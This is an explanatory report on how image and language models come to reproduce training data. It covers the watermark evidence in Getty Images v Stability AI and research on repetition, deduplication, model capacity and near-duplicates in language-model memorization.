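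For the trial, Getty's side ran prompts through seven versions of the model. It copied some prompts from Getty captions, had ChatGPT reword others, and invented the rest, including short ones such as "Obama, news photo" and "Vector art spaceship". In versions 1.2 to 2.1, prompts with "news photo" produced Getty marks. The "vector art" prompt produced iStock marks in versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and every other marked picture from these experiments bore Getty's name. The model had evidently learned which mark goes with which kind of picture. Brox thought "news photo" worked because Getty's websites contain so many news photos.

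About 2,600 attempts on two later versions, XL 1.0 and 1.6, produced no watermarks. (Despite its number, 1.6 came out after XL.) In separate experiments, Getty obtained one watermarked picture of the actor Donald Glover from XL and three of a stadium in Brisbane from 1.6. Two of the four prompts were exact Getty captions, one was a reworded caption, and one ended with "Getty Images stock photo".

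Both experts accepted that these experiments prove only that marks can appear. To estimate how often they do, Stability took 1,000 random prompts that real users had written for the early versions. It requested 4,000 pictures from each of four versions (1.4, 2.1, XL 1.0 and 1.6) and found no marks. The experts considered both sets of prompts unrepresentative. Many of Getty's prompts came from captions of the kind the model had trained on, which probably made marks seem more common than they are. Stability's prompts came from a collection that leans towards users who make art, so its test probably underestimated how often marks appear.

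Stability's sample was also small. If one prompt in 1,000 produced a watermark, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would still have a 37% chance of including no such prompt. According to Getty, people had made 170 million images on DreamStudio, Stability's own website, by October 2022. If only one in 10,000 had a watermark, 17,000 images would have been marked, but a test of 4,000 images would probably have found none.

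The parties also disagreed about whether anyone uses Getty captions as prompts. In a sample of 10,000 prompts that users of XL and 1.6 wrote in 2025, only one shared five or more words with a Getty caption, the common phrase "a flower in the middle of the desert". Captions also do not reliably produce marks. Stability tested 525 captions that people had typed into Getty's own image generator, made about 2,100 pictures with each of the same four versions, and got at most one with marks.

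### What filtering changed

Before training, a developer can run a program that estimates the probability that each picture has a watermark, and discard pictures above a threshold. There is no evidence that anyone did this for version 1.1. For version 1.2, the developers kept only pictures with an estimated probability below 0.5, so a picture with a faint or partly hidden mark could score 0.4 and stay in. Brox did not know whether the threshold was cautious or how many marked pictures got through, but the experts agreed that even the best filter misses some.

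Version 1.2 may also have still drawn watermarks because it started from the weights of version 1.1, which had presumably trained on unfiltered pictures. Filtering the data for later training does not directly remove what a network has already learned. Nobody at the trial measured how much each cause contributed.

Stability made a greater effort to prevent watermarks in XL. In March 2023, employees discussed a better watermark detector and a "dewatermarked" copy of the dataset, and one proposed resuming training from an earlier set of weights with the cleaned data. Some test versions drew furniture that nobody had asked for, which one employee linked to a tool the team called the "watermark killer". A later test version seemed to produce neither watermarks nor unrequested furniture.

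The table summarizes the evidence for each group of versions, along with the court's conclusion about users in Britain.

| Version | Getty's main experiments | Pictures from ordinary users | Court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Getty and iStock marks | iStock marks | At least one user saw each mark |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Getty marks | Getty marks, from 2.1 | At least one user of each version saw a Getty mark |
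| XL 1.0 and 1.6 | No marks | None after release | No evidence that any user saw a mark |

The High Court inferred that filtering had solved the problem in ordinary use. This is plausible, since Getty's staff searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord and found no complaints about the later versions. But the versions also differed in their training data, and no one tested the same model with and without a filter. Stability held 243 million pictures made by DreamStudio users, which could have been used to estimate much more accurately how common the watermarks were. Getty decided not to ask for them after Stability's lawyers objected to the cost.

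### The trade mark finding

For each version, Getty had to show that at least one user in Britain had probably generated a watermark, not that watermarks were common. Stability did not argue that the number of watermarks was too small to matter. The judge also had to consider how clear the watermarks were, because some were too blurred to resemble Getty's or iStock's.

The judge sided with Getty on two points. For versions 1.2 to 1.4, the iStock marks on two example pictures infringed iStock's trade marks, but only for people who had used Stability's own services, not those who had downloaded the model from the pages of the university group that first published it. For the 2.x versions, the Getty mark on one of the temple garden pictures was similar enough to the real one to cause confusion. Getty's claim that the marks damaged its reputation failed, as did its copyright claim over the model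 itself.

The judge called the findings "historic and extremely limited in scope" and said it was impossible to know how many similar marks users had generated. In a further High Court ruling in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the same judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the findings. By then, all the versions in question had been retired.

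### What a mark reveals about the training data

A legible Getty watermark on a generated picture is strong evidence that the model trained on pictures with that watermark. These were probably preview versions, since Getty's licensed copies have no watermark. The training pictures were probably numerous and varied, and some of them either got past a filter or were in the data before anyone applied one.

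A watermark in a generated image does not identify which training pictures it came from. Millions of photographs carry the same banner, and the picture beneath it may resemble none of them. To show that a model had memorized a particular photograph, someone would have to match the scene itself. Nor does a watermark show how many marked pictures were in the training data. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the judge declined to estimate how many Getty works Stability had used, partly because there was no evidence of how the number of marked training pictures relates to the number of marks in the output.

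A Getty watermark in a generated image doesn't prove that anyone scraped Getty's own website. The marked previews could have come from reposts, such as the Pinterest copies that one Stability employee blamed. Hidden watermarks that survive copying have the same limitation. Cui and colleagues gave ten owners different hidden messages and could read each one from the generated pictures almost perfectly, but such a message identifies the owner, not the website that supplied the copy. In the Getty case, the proof came from Stability's admission that it had used at least some images from Getty's websites.

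The absence of a watermark in a model's output is even weaker evidence about its training data. Newspapers publish licensed Getty photographs without the watermark, and a watermark filter would not remove those copies. Stability admitted training XL and 1.6 on at least one of the sample works that Getty relied on in court, but neither version is known to have produced a Getty watermark for an ordinary user after its release.

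## How repetition makes a language model recite text

An image model can put a watermark on a new picture because it trained on thousands of different pictures with the same mark. A licence or book passage is usually repeated word for word, so a language model that trains on many copies can learn the entire sequence. The number of copies needed depends on the model's size, the amount of other training text, and when the copies appear during training.

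### From one update to a whole passage

A language model first computes a score for each possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the total. Differentiating the loss at one position, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, shows how strongly training pushes each score up or down:

push on the correct token's score = 1 − p

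push on any other token's score = −(that token's own probability)

The upward push is 0.8 when the correct token has a probability of 0.2, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. Repeated training on a passage therefore mostly affects the tokens that the model cannot yet predict, such as names, numbers and unusual word choices.

Each training update changes the model's weights only slightly, so one copy of a passage makes its tokens a little more probable, and the next copy raises those probabilities further. The effect is strongest when the preceding tokens match those in the passage, which is why a model may recite a passage after its exact opening words but not after a vague request.

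As a simplified example, suppose each correct token in a 50-token suffix starts with a probability of 0.2, and each copy multiplies the token's odds, p/(1 − p), by 1.5.

| Copies | Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 4 | 0.56 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.74 |

Greedy decoding would recite the suffix after four copies, but sampling would need 16 copies to produce it in most attempts. In real passages, some tokens are harder to predict than others, and a single token whose probability stays at 0.01 keeps the probability of the whole suffix below 1%, however well the model predicts the rest.

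### How other text wears a passage away

Between two copies of a passage, the model trains on much other text, which changes the same weights. Some of these changes make the passage less probable again. Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can do the same.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured these opposing effects in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and saved weights from many stages of training. They scored how closely each update's direction matched the direction that would lower a given passage's loss. This score, called alignment, runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the update makes the passage less probable.

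One experiment compared four groups of 32 passages. The model had memorized the passages in two of the groups, one with more than five copies of each passage and the other with at most five. The other two groups had similar numbers of copies but had not been memorized. In the model with 1 billion weights, training on a passage had an alignment with that same passage of 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with many copies, about 0.25 for memorized passages with few copies, and 0.18 for the rest. The model evidently learned more from each copy of the passages it ended up memorizing.

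For most of training, the other training data weakened the model's memory of the memorized passages with many copies, but had almost no net effect on those with few. This suggests that most recited text needs repetition because each new copy has to restore what the model has lost since the last one. A few passages seem to depend on changes to the weights that other text happens not to disturb, so the model can retain them without repetition. The experiment does not show how common these passages are, because the researchers chose only passages that the model had memorized. They also had to simulate the updates by adding each passage to a batch of other data at the saved stages of training.

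Much of the learning happened early. The loss on memorized passages with many copies diverged from the loss on control passages after 256 training steps, less than 1% of the total. By step 10,000, the model's first choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, although many passages still failed the exact-copy test. A few changed tokens are enough to fail that test, and small numerical differences between computers can change them. This is probably why Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized.

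### The first large measurements

The best-known early figures come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, on passages from its training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Because a random sample would contain very few heavily repeated passages, they drew 1,000 passages for each combination of length and number of copies, as far as the data allowed. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced those 50 exactly.

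The share of passages a model completed rose with the model's size, the number of copies, and the length of the prompt. A model ten times as large completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share by a roughly constant amount. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text, to find out how many of these passages a model could complete without having memorized them. GPT-2 completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its matches must have come from training on those passages or copies of them.

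These high percentages apply to a sample full of repeated text. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed the last 50 tokens in 7% of cases, and GPT-2 did so in 2%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated large amounts of text without a prompt from models with up to 1.5 billion weights and searched it for 100-character sequences from the training data. A sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. It would have appeared only 10 times as often if the models generated sequences in proportion to their frequency in the data. Doubling the number of training epochs roughly tripled the number of reproductions,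 whether a sequence had few copies or many.

This steep rise need not contradict the steady one that Carlini and colleagues found, because they used greedy decoding and Kandpal and colleagues used sampling. In the example above, going from 8 to 16 copies makes no difference to greedy decoding but makes the suffix about 1,000 times as likely under sampling. Kandpal and colleagues did not explain the steep rise, but this kind of compounding is plausibly at least part of the explanation.

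They also compared two models with 1.5 billion weights. One had trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and the other on a version of C4 with repeated stretches of 50 tokens or more removed. In a million samples from each, the first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the second produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. The models differed mainly in how much duplicated text they had trained on, so this is much stronger evidence that repetition causes recitation than a correlation within one dataset.

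Carlini and colleagues tested models trained on the same two versions of C4 and found a smaller difference, perhaps because they gave the models the opening of each passage. The model trained on deduplicated text completed 1.2% of passages that had fewer than 35 copies in the original data, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original text. Deduplication did not help with the most repeated passages. The researchers suspected that the deduplication software had missed some copies, such as near-duplicates.

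### Why natural copies are hard to interpret

Text with many copies on the web includes licences, cookie notices and lists, which are often simple or formulaic. A model might complete them easily even if they were rare. When a passage with 500 copies is easier to extract than one with five, some of the difference may therefore come from the text itself rather than the number of copies.

Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem with T5, a family of models that learn by filling in deleted words. T5 was better at restoring passages with 138 to 158 copies than those with 159 to 196. They found that the group with fewer copies consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

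Comparing models from different developers is also unreliable. The 66-billion-weight version of OPT, a family of models from Meta, recited less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had removed duplicates, but they had also left out parts of the Pile and added other sources. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether OPT recited less because duplicates had been removed or because it was trained on different data.

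A count of exact copies can also be misleading, because it leaves out near-duplicates and doesn't record when the copies appeared in training or how much other text came between them. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers have to decide at random which passages to repeat and how often.

### Hubble: passages with a random number of copies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a set of language models for research on memorization. The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each of the four combinations, the researchers trained a standard model and a second one on the same data plus inserted passages. These included 1,000-character extracts from books, recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies and questions from standard tests.

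The researchers randomly assigned each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, so passages with 256 copies should be no simpler on average than passages with none. Some of the smaller collections used fewer levels. Before inserting the passages, the researchers removed 7,540 documents with matching text from the web data so that the copy counts would be accurate. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

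A passage leaves a trace in the model before the model can recite it. Comparing the model's loss on passages that have a given number of copies in the training data with its loss on passages that have none can reveal this trace. Each figure in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen book extract with that many copies has a lower loss than one with no copies, so 0.5 means no difference. The extracts come from little-read books, and both models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

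| Copies | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

The larger model reached 0.73 with 16 copies, and the smaller one needed 64. The result for a single copy is barely distinguishable from chance. The standard 8-billion-weight model, which had not been trained on these extracts, scored 0.52 on the same comparison.

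A model needs more copies of a passage to recite it than to predict it better. After training on 100 billion tokens, the larger model had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies in the training data. But when Wei and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of a passage and asked for the next 100, it did measurably better than on unseen passages only with 16 or more copies. Testing only for recitation would therefore miss the effect of four copies.

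Facts were easier to recover than long passages. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model supplied a missing personal detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the other details, but it did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. For example, the models could complete a person's long random identification code when given the rest of the biography, but they continued with a generic statement when given only the name. A single copy raised the model's accuracy on some test questions.

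The researchers expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize, because other web pages discuss those books. Popularity made no noticeable difference in the smaller models and only a slight one in the larger models. Exact repetition apparently mattered far more than popularity, at least for these short extracts.

### Dilution and timing

The 500-billion-token training set had the same insertions as the 100-billion-token set, but five times as much other text. On nearly every test, models trained on the larger set needed more copies to reach the same level of memorization. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that memorization depends on how often a passage occurs relative to the size of the training set. But the experiment compared only two sizes, so it cannot show that five times as many copies would exactly cancel out five times as much data.

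Dilution is consistent with the Pythia account of forgetting, since a larger training set leaves more time for other updates to undo the effect of each copy. A second Hubble experiment tested forgetting directly. The researchers trained six models, each with 1 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, and inserted all the copies during a single half or quarter of training. When the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model with the same copies spread over all of training.

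Weights saved during training showed that memorization of passages with 256 copies increased as long as the copies kept coming, peaked when they stopped, and then declined. The number of copies in a dataset is therefore not enough to predict whether a finished model will recite a passage. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive material early in training, although they tested this only on the smaller models. In Pythia, training on other text reduced memorization less in larger models, so early placement may protect sensitive material less in those models.

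This can be reconciled with Pythia's early memorization, because the passages that Pythia memorized early and kept were mostly ones whose copies continued to appear. In the Hubble experiment, the passages did not appear again after the first quarter. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can learn a passage early but usually needs further copies to keep it.

### When the copies are cut in different places

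Ordinary training presents every copy of a passage in the same order, from left to right. Many models that complete code also train on a task called fill-in-the-middle. The training software cuts a section out of a document, moves it to the end, and trains the model to produce it from the text on both sides. It cuts each copy in a different place, so the model trains on the same passage in many arrangements.

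von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, compared the two methods in a pair of models with 3 billion weights. Both trained on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts with between 1 and 128 copies. The researchers had spread the excerpts so that each group was about equally predictable beforehand. They then gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability of the next 32. They counted a stretch as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%.

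Of about 337,000 stretches of text, 3,279 could be extracted from the model with ordinary training and 2,230 from the other model. Both figures are below 1% of the total, partly because most stretches came from the middle of an excerpt, and prompts from the beginning worked much better.

With ordinary training, each further copy added fewer extractable stretches of text than the one before, much as in the earlier results for GPT-Neo. With fill-in-the-middle training, the number of extractable stretches was very low at first but grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, and at 128 copies it was slightly higher than with ordinary training. For longer stretches, fill-in-the-middle took more copies to catch up. The likely reason is that identical copies keep strengthening the same continuation, while fill-in-the-middle cuts each copy differently and so spreads the learning over many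 partial continuations.

Even a model trained to use the text on both sides of a gap depended mainly on the text before it. When von Arx and Dieudonné replaced the true prefix with unrelated text, recall nearly disappeared, but replacing the text after the gap reduced recall much less. The training method can make an even larger difference. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, found that language models trained to restore masked words leaked much less memorized personal data than next-token models given the same prompts.

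### How much a model can store

A model has a limited number of weights in which to store its training data, however often the data repeat. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated this storage limit by treating a model as a text compressor. If a model gives a text the probability P, a compression program can use the model to encode that text in −log₂ P bits, so better predictions produce shorter codes. The number of bits saved measures how much information about the text the weights contain.

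With ordinary prose, some of the saving comes from general knowledge of the language. To rule this out, the researchers trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn. The amount of information in such a sequence is known exactly. For example, 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contain 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model reduces the code to 204 bits, it has stored 500 bits about that sequence.

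As the researchers added more random sequences, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits did not store data.

At this rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold:

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

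Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Dividing its capacity equally among those tokens would give about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for a page of 1,000 tokens. Two bits would make the exact text of the page four times as probable as before, which is far too little for the model to recite it. Such a model can recite a passage only if the passage takes up far more than an equal share of its capacity, and repetition is one of the main ways this happens.

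If general knowledge of language leaves about 3 bits of uncertainty per token, the model could store 9.6 billion tokens, or 0.06% of its training data, by using all its capacity for exact text. The true figure should be lower, because the weights also hold grammar, facts and everything else the model has learned. But the model needs to store repeated text only once. A notice that appears a million times takes up no more capacity than if it appeared once, but it accounts for a million times as much of the training data.

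The same calculation gives a much higher ceiling for the 6-billion-weight model that Carlini and colleagues tested. The model could store about 7 billion of the Pile's roughly 325 billion tokens, or 2%, so their estimate that it had memorized at least 1% is compatible with the limit. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives a range of 0.1% to 10% from earlier studies, but warns that these are averages for particular models, datasets and extraction methods. A percentage from a model with a small training set should not be applied to one trained on 15 trillion tokens.

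The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is uncertain. The models in the main capacity tests had at most about 7 million weights, so applying it to a model with 8 billion is more than a thousandfold extrapolation. Other tests give lower numbers. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, which would give the larger model a capacity of 2 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the method of Morris and colleagues to a different task and finds 0.78 bits per weight, or about 0.8 gigabytes for the same model.

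When Morris and colleagues repeated their tests with real text, they found that models stored more about individual texts as the dataset grew, until it exceeded the models' capacity. Beyond that point, the models stored less about each text and relied more on patterns shared by many. This agrees with the experiments on portraits, in which networks trained on larger sets stopped copying and drew new faces.

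A model with 8 billion weights is far too small to contain most of its training data, but it has ample room for a particular book. At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs about 300,000 bits, roughly one part in 100,000 of the model's estimated capacity.

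## Boilerplate and near-duplicates: recalled or predicted?

Even a model that can store a whole novel does not need to store everything it reproduces, because a capable model can complete very predictable text without having trained on it. An exact match with a training passage may therefore come from a stored passage, a general pattern or both, and what it reveals about the training data depends on the kind of text.

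A model that recites a paragraph of the GNU General Public License must have stored it, because the wording is too particular to guess. But a very large number of software projects include the same licence, so the match does not show which of them were in the training data.

A list that runs from "Item 1" to "Item 60" has only one sensible continuation after the first few lines. The model would complete it equally well without having trained on the page it came from, so a match isn't evidence that the model trained on that page.

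Completing a templated web page falls between recall and prediction. Many Wikipedia articles on small places in Virginia, for example, consist of a name, the words "is an unincorporated community in", a county and the state. A model that has stored this formula can complete such an article if the prompt includes the names. Only a detail it could neither copy from the prompt nor guess, such as an exact population figure, would suggest it had trained on that particular article.

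Finally, some text exists in one copy and follows no template, such as a personal page describing a grandmother's pickled plums and the cellar where she kept the jars. If a model reproduces 50 tokens of that page, it almost certainly trained on the page or on something copied from it.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, turned distinctions like these into rules that software can apply. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. For each model, they took a published list of the training passages it could complete, meaning that when given 32 tokens it produced the next 32 exactly. They then sorted these passages into three categories.

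| Category | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Licences, liturgy, web-page boilerplate |
| Reconstruction | Text that repeats itself or counts in equal steps | Numbered code, chapter lists |
| Recollection | Everything else | Less common legal and religious passages, irregular code templates |

Under these rules, the licence counts as recitation, the numbered list as reconstruction and the personal page as recollection. The article on a place in Virginia fits less well because its stock wording has many copies, but a passage that includes the place's name may have only one, and the software detects no templates except repetition and counting.

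Recitation accounted for most of the completed passages at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of the passages in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. Reconstruction's share barely changed, which suggests that even the smallest model could continue simple patterns almost as well as the largest.

The threshold of six copies comes from the data. Among passages with few copies, those a model completed were much more predictable to it than those it did not complete. This difference was largest at six copies and nearly vanished among heavily duplicated passages.

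To test whether the categories reflect real differences, Prashanth and colleagues tried to predict which passages a model would complete. They compared a single formula for all passages with a separate formula for each category. The separate formulas were more accurate overall, although the one for recollection gave many false alarms. They were also more accurate than formulas based on a three-way division that a program chose by trying many cut-offs.

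In the formulas for recited and recollected passages, an unusual prompt made completion more likely, probably because such a prompt occurs before only one continuation and so identifies it. It had no such effect for reconstructed passages. Additional copies made completion more likely when a passage had fewer than six, but made almost no difference beyond that. This is hard to reconcile with the Hubble experiment, in which memorization kept increasing up to 256 copies. Hubble is the better guide to the effect of additional copies because its copy numbers were assigned at random.

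The boundaries between the categories are open to dispute. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) compares several groupings by how well a trained classifier can tell the groups apart. A three-group version that merged reconstruction with recollection scored 83, while several four-group versions scored between 59 and 64. Part of that gap arises because three groups are easier to tell apart than four.

Recollection is also a leftover category, and some of the passages in it may be less rare than they look. Prashanth and colleagues counted only exact copies, but many recollected passages were legal or religious texts, which tend to exist in several slightly different versions. They suspect that the models had learned the small differences in wording between translations of a religious text, or in numbering between versions of a legal one.

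### Boilerplate that nobody asked for

Boilerplate can appear even when the prompt is nearly empty. Copilot, for example, suggested the GNU licence for an empty file. Many source files begin with a licence, so one is a reasonable prediction there, and once the first line is in place, the model produces the rest from memory.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, makes a similar mistake with sound. Users have found that it sometimes transcribes silence as a subtitle credit, such as a line naming the volunteer community of Amara.org, a subtitling website. OpenAI trained Whisper on audio from the web with matching transcripts, and subtitlers often put their credits where no one is speaking. The model probably learned to associate silence with those credits.

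As with Getty's watermark on a new picture, the wording of the licence or credit must be in the weights, but the model learned to put a licence at the start of a file, or a credit over silence, from many different training items. Neither the licence nor the credit identifies any one source.

### Comparing models with and without an item

A more direct way to separate recall from prediction is to train models with and without a given item and compare them. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of an item x as follows:

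mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x for which the model's top prediction is correct, given all the preceding tokens. The table applies the definition to the four texts from the start of this section, using invented figures. The last column shows what would happen if the developers also removed every copy and near-duplicate.

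| Text | Accuracy with the item | Accuracy without it | Counterfactual memorization | Accuracy without any version of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Numbered list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Templated page | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Personal page | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The licence scores zero because removing one copy leaves thousands of others, while the numbered list scores zero because the model doesn't need any copy of it. The last column distinguishes the two cases. Without any version of the licence, accuracy falls to 0.55, so the model had memorized the licence even though no single copy mattered. A low score therefore means that the model did not depend on that one item, but it may still have memorized the text.

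Measuring these scores requires many models. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 models saw any given document in training and the other 300 did not, so the researchers could score every document with the same 400 models.

Unusual text scored highest in a collection of news pages. A notice in capital letters from the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65, and a recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles scored 0.58. A report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Two articles on stock options, which differed in little more than company names, dates and prices, each scored less than 0.04.

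Duplicates lower the score quickly in this design. Suppose a document has ten other copies, each with a 25% chance of being in a given model's training data. A model trained without the document still has a 94% chance of having trained on at least one copy (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Some of the most difficult texts, such as badly formatted pages, had low scores because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly.

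The models had 112 million weights and trained for 60 epochs, far more than is usual for a large model, so the scores themselves do not carry over to commercial systems. Nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of such a system either. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs only the finished model. They compare the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data:

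ratio = P(suffix | its own prefix) / average P(suffix | random prefix)

If a prompt about a murder leads to the name "John Doe", for instance, the ratio may be low because that name is a common placeholder and fairly likely after many other prompts. A rare name that the model produces only after one particular sentence has a high ratio. With the largest OPT and Llama models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier methods would have counted as memorized failed this test. About 40% of the passages in a standard test set also failed, although each occurs only once in the training data.

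Despite these percentages, the models may have memorized some of those passages. The test shows only whether a suffix belongs with one particular prefix. A cookie notice can follow an article on any subject, so its ratio may be low even if the model has stored every word. Tiwari and colleagues also checked the test against retraining for just 50 passages, in a model with 124 million weights. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71.

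### When fitting a rare example improves accuracy

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, whose definition Zhang and colleagues adapted, argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a model may need to fit rare examples to be accurate. A high score for a single rare page therefore may not be a flaw in the training method.

Feldman's argument is about classifiers, which assign labels to items, such as species names to photographs of birds. Many kinds of data have a few common subgroups and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs in a training set are each the only example of their subgroup, such as one species in its juvenile plumage. A single photograph does not give the training method enough information to distinguish an oddity that will never recur from a subgroup that users will photograph again.

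If these subgroups typically make up about one in 10,000 of all bird photographs, the cost of getting all 2,000 training examples wrong is roughly:

extra error = 2,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.2

The classifier's error rate on new photographs would be about 20 percentage points higher than that of the best possible classifier. To avoid this, it has to fit all the single examples, including those that turn out to be useless, because there is no way to tell from the data in advance which ones will be useful.

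The argument depends on how rare the subgroups are. If each made up only one in 10 million photographs, the same calculation would give an extra error of 0.0002, and fitting them would hardly matter. The result also assumes that learning the label of one example helps with others in the same subgroup.

Feldman's argument carries over to language models only in part. Only one web page in the training data might give a minor poet's birthplace, and a model that retains this fact can better predict other texts about the poet. The exact wording of the page, or a phone number at the bottom of it, is unlikely to help the model predict anything else. The argument is therefore a better reason for a model to retain rare facts than for it to recite the pages they came from.

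### How variants reinforce one another

Training on a near-duplicate, like training on an exact copy, raises the probability of every token it shares with the original, especially where the preceding tokens match too. A word changed in one variant still appears in the others, so the set of variants can teach a model the original almost as well as exact copies would. Stable Diffusion similarly learned a room from shop photographs that showed it with many different carpets.

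Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested this with artificial 100-token passages. They inserted each of 100 passages ten times into one of 100 public-domain books, then trained an existing model with 1.3 billion weights on the books for one epoch. In some runs all ten copies were identical, while in others nine of the ten each had some tokens replaced at random positions.

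To measure memorization, the researchers compared the model's loss on the original passages with its loss on 100 similar passages that were not in the books. They adjusted both losses for how predictable the text was to another model. The result is an AUC, as in the Hubble comparison of book extracts, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Versions in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
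| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original alone | 0.59 |

Replacing 4 tokens in 100 made little difference to memorization, and versions with 32 replaced still contributed to it. The steep drop between 4 and 32 replacements makes sense if a token is easiest to learn when the tokens just before it are also unchanged. The chance that a given token and the five before it are all unchanged in one version is about 0.96⁶, or 78%, with 4 replacements and about 0.68⁶, or 10%, with 32.

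*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a later version of the study, measures how many exact copies a near-duplicate is equivalent to, which the AUC does not show. The researchers trained models on different numbers of exact copies and found which number had the same effect as a given set of variants. A near-duplicate with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

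The paper's summary gives a higher figure, "as much as 0.8", which matches the top of the range for passages with about 10% of their tokens edited in any way. That range includes insertions, which do less damage than replacements. When the researchers inserted a random token after every 20 tokens, the variant still counted for 0.83 of a copy. Rearranging a passage so that 10% of its token pairs were in the wrong order did more harm, reducing the figure to about 0.53.

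Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. When 10 tokens were replaced, using plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised a near-duplicate's value only from 0.54 to 0.65 of an exact copy. Paraphrases by three language models counted for 0.13 to 0.34 of a copy, and those that kept more of the original wording counted for more. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might respond more to meaning. The models they tested were small and had done most of their training before the experiment.

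Near-duplicates are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset from which its developers had already removed near-identical documents. On average, each passage also had an estimated 4,000 near-duplicates that differed from it by at most 14 edits. The experiments suggest that each near-duplicate counts for at least 0.6 of an exact copy, so together they would count for at least 2,400, more than the roughly 1,000 exact copies. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which share a template and differ mainly in the name and a few details.

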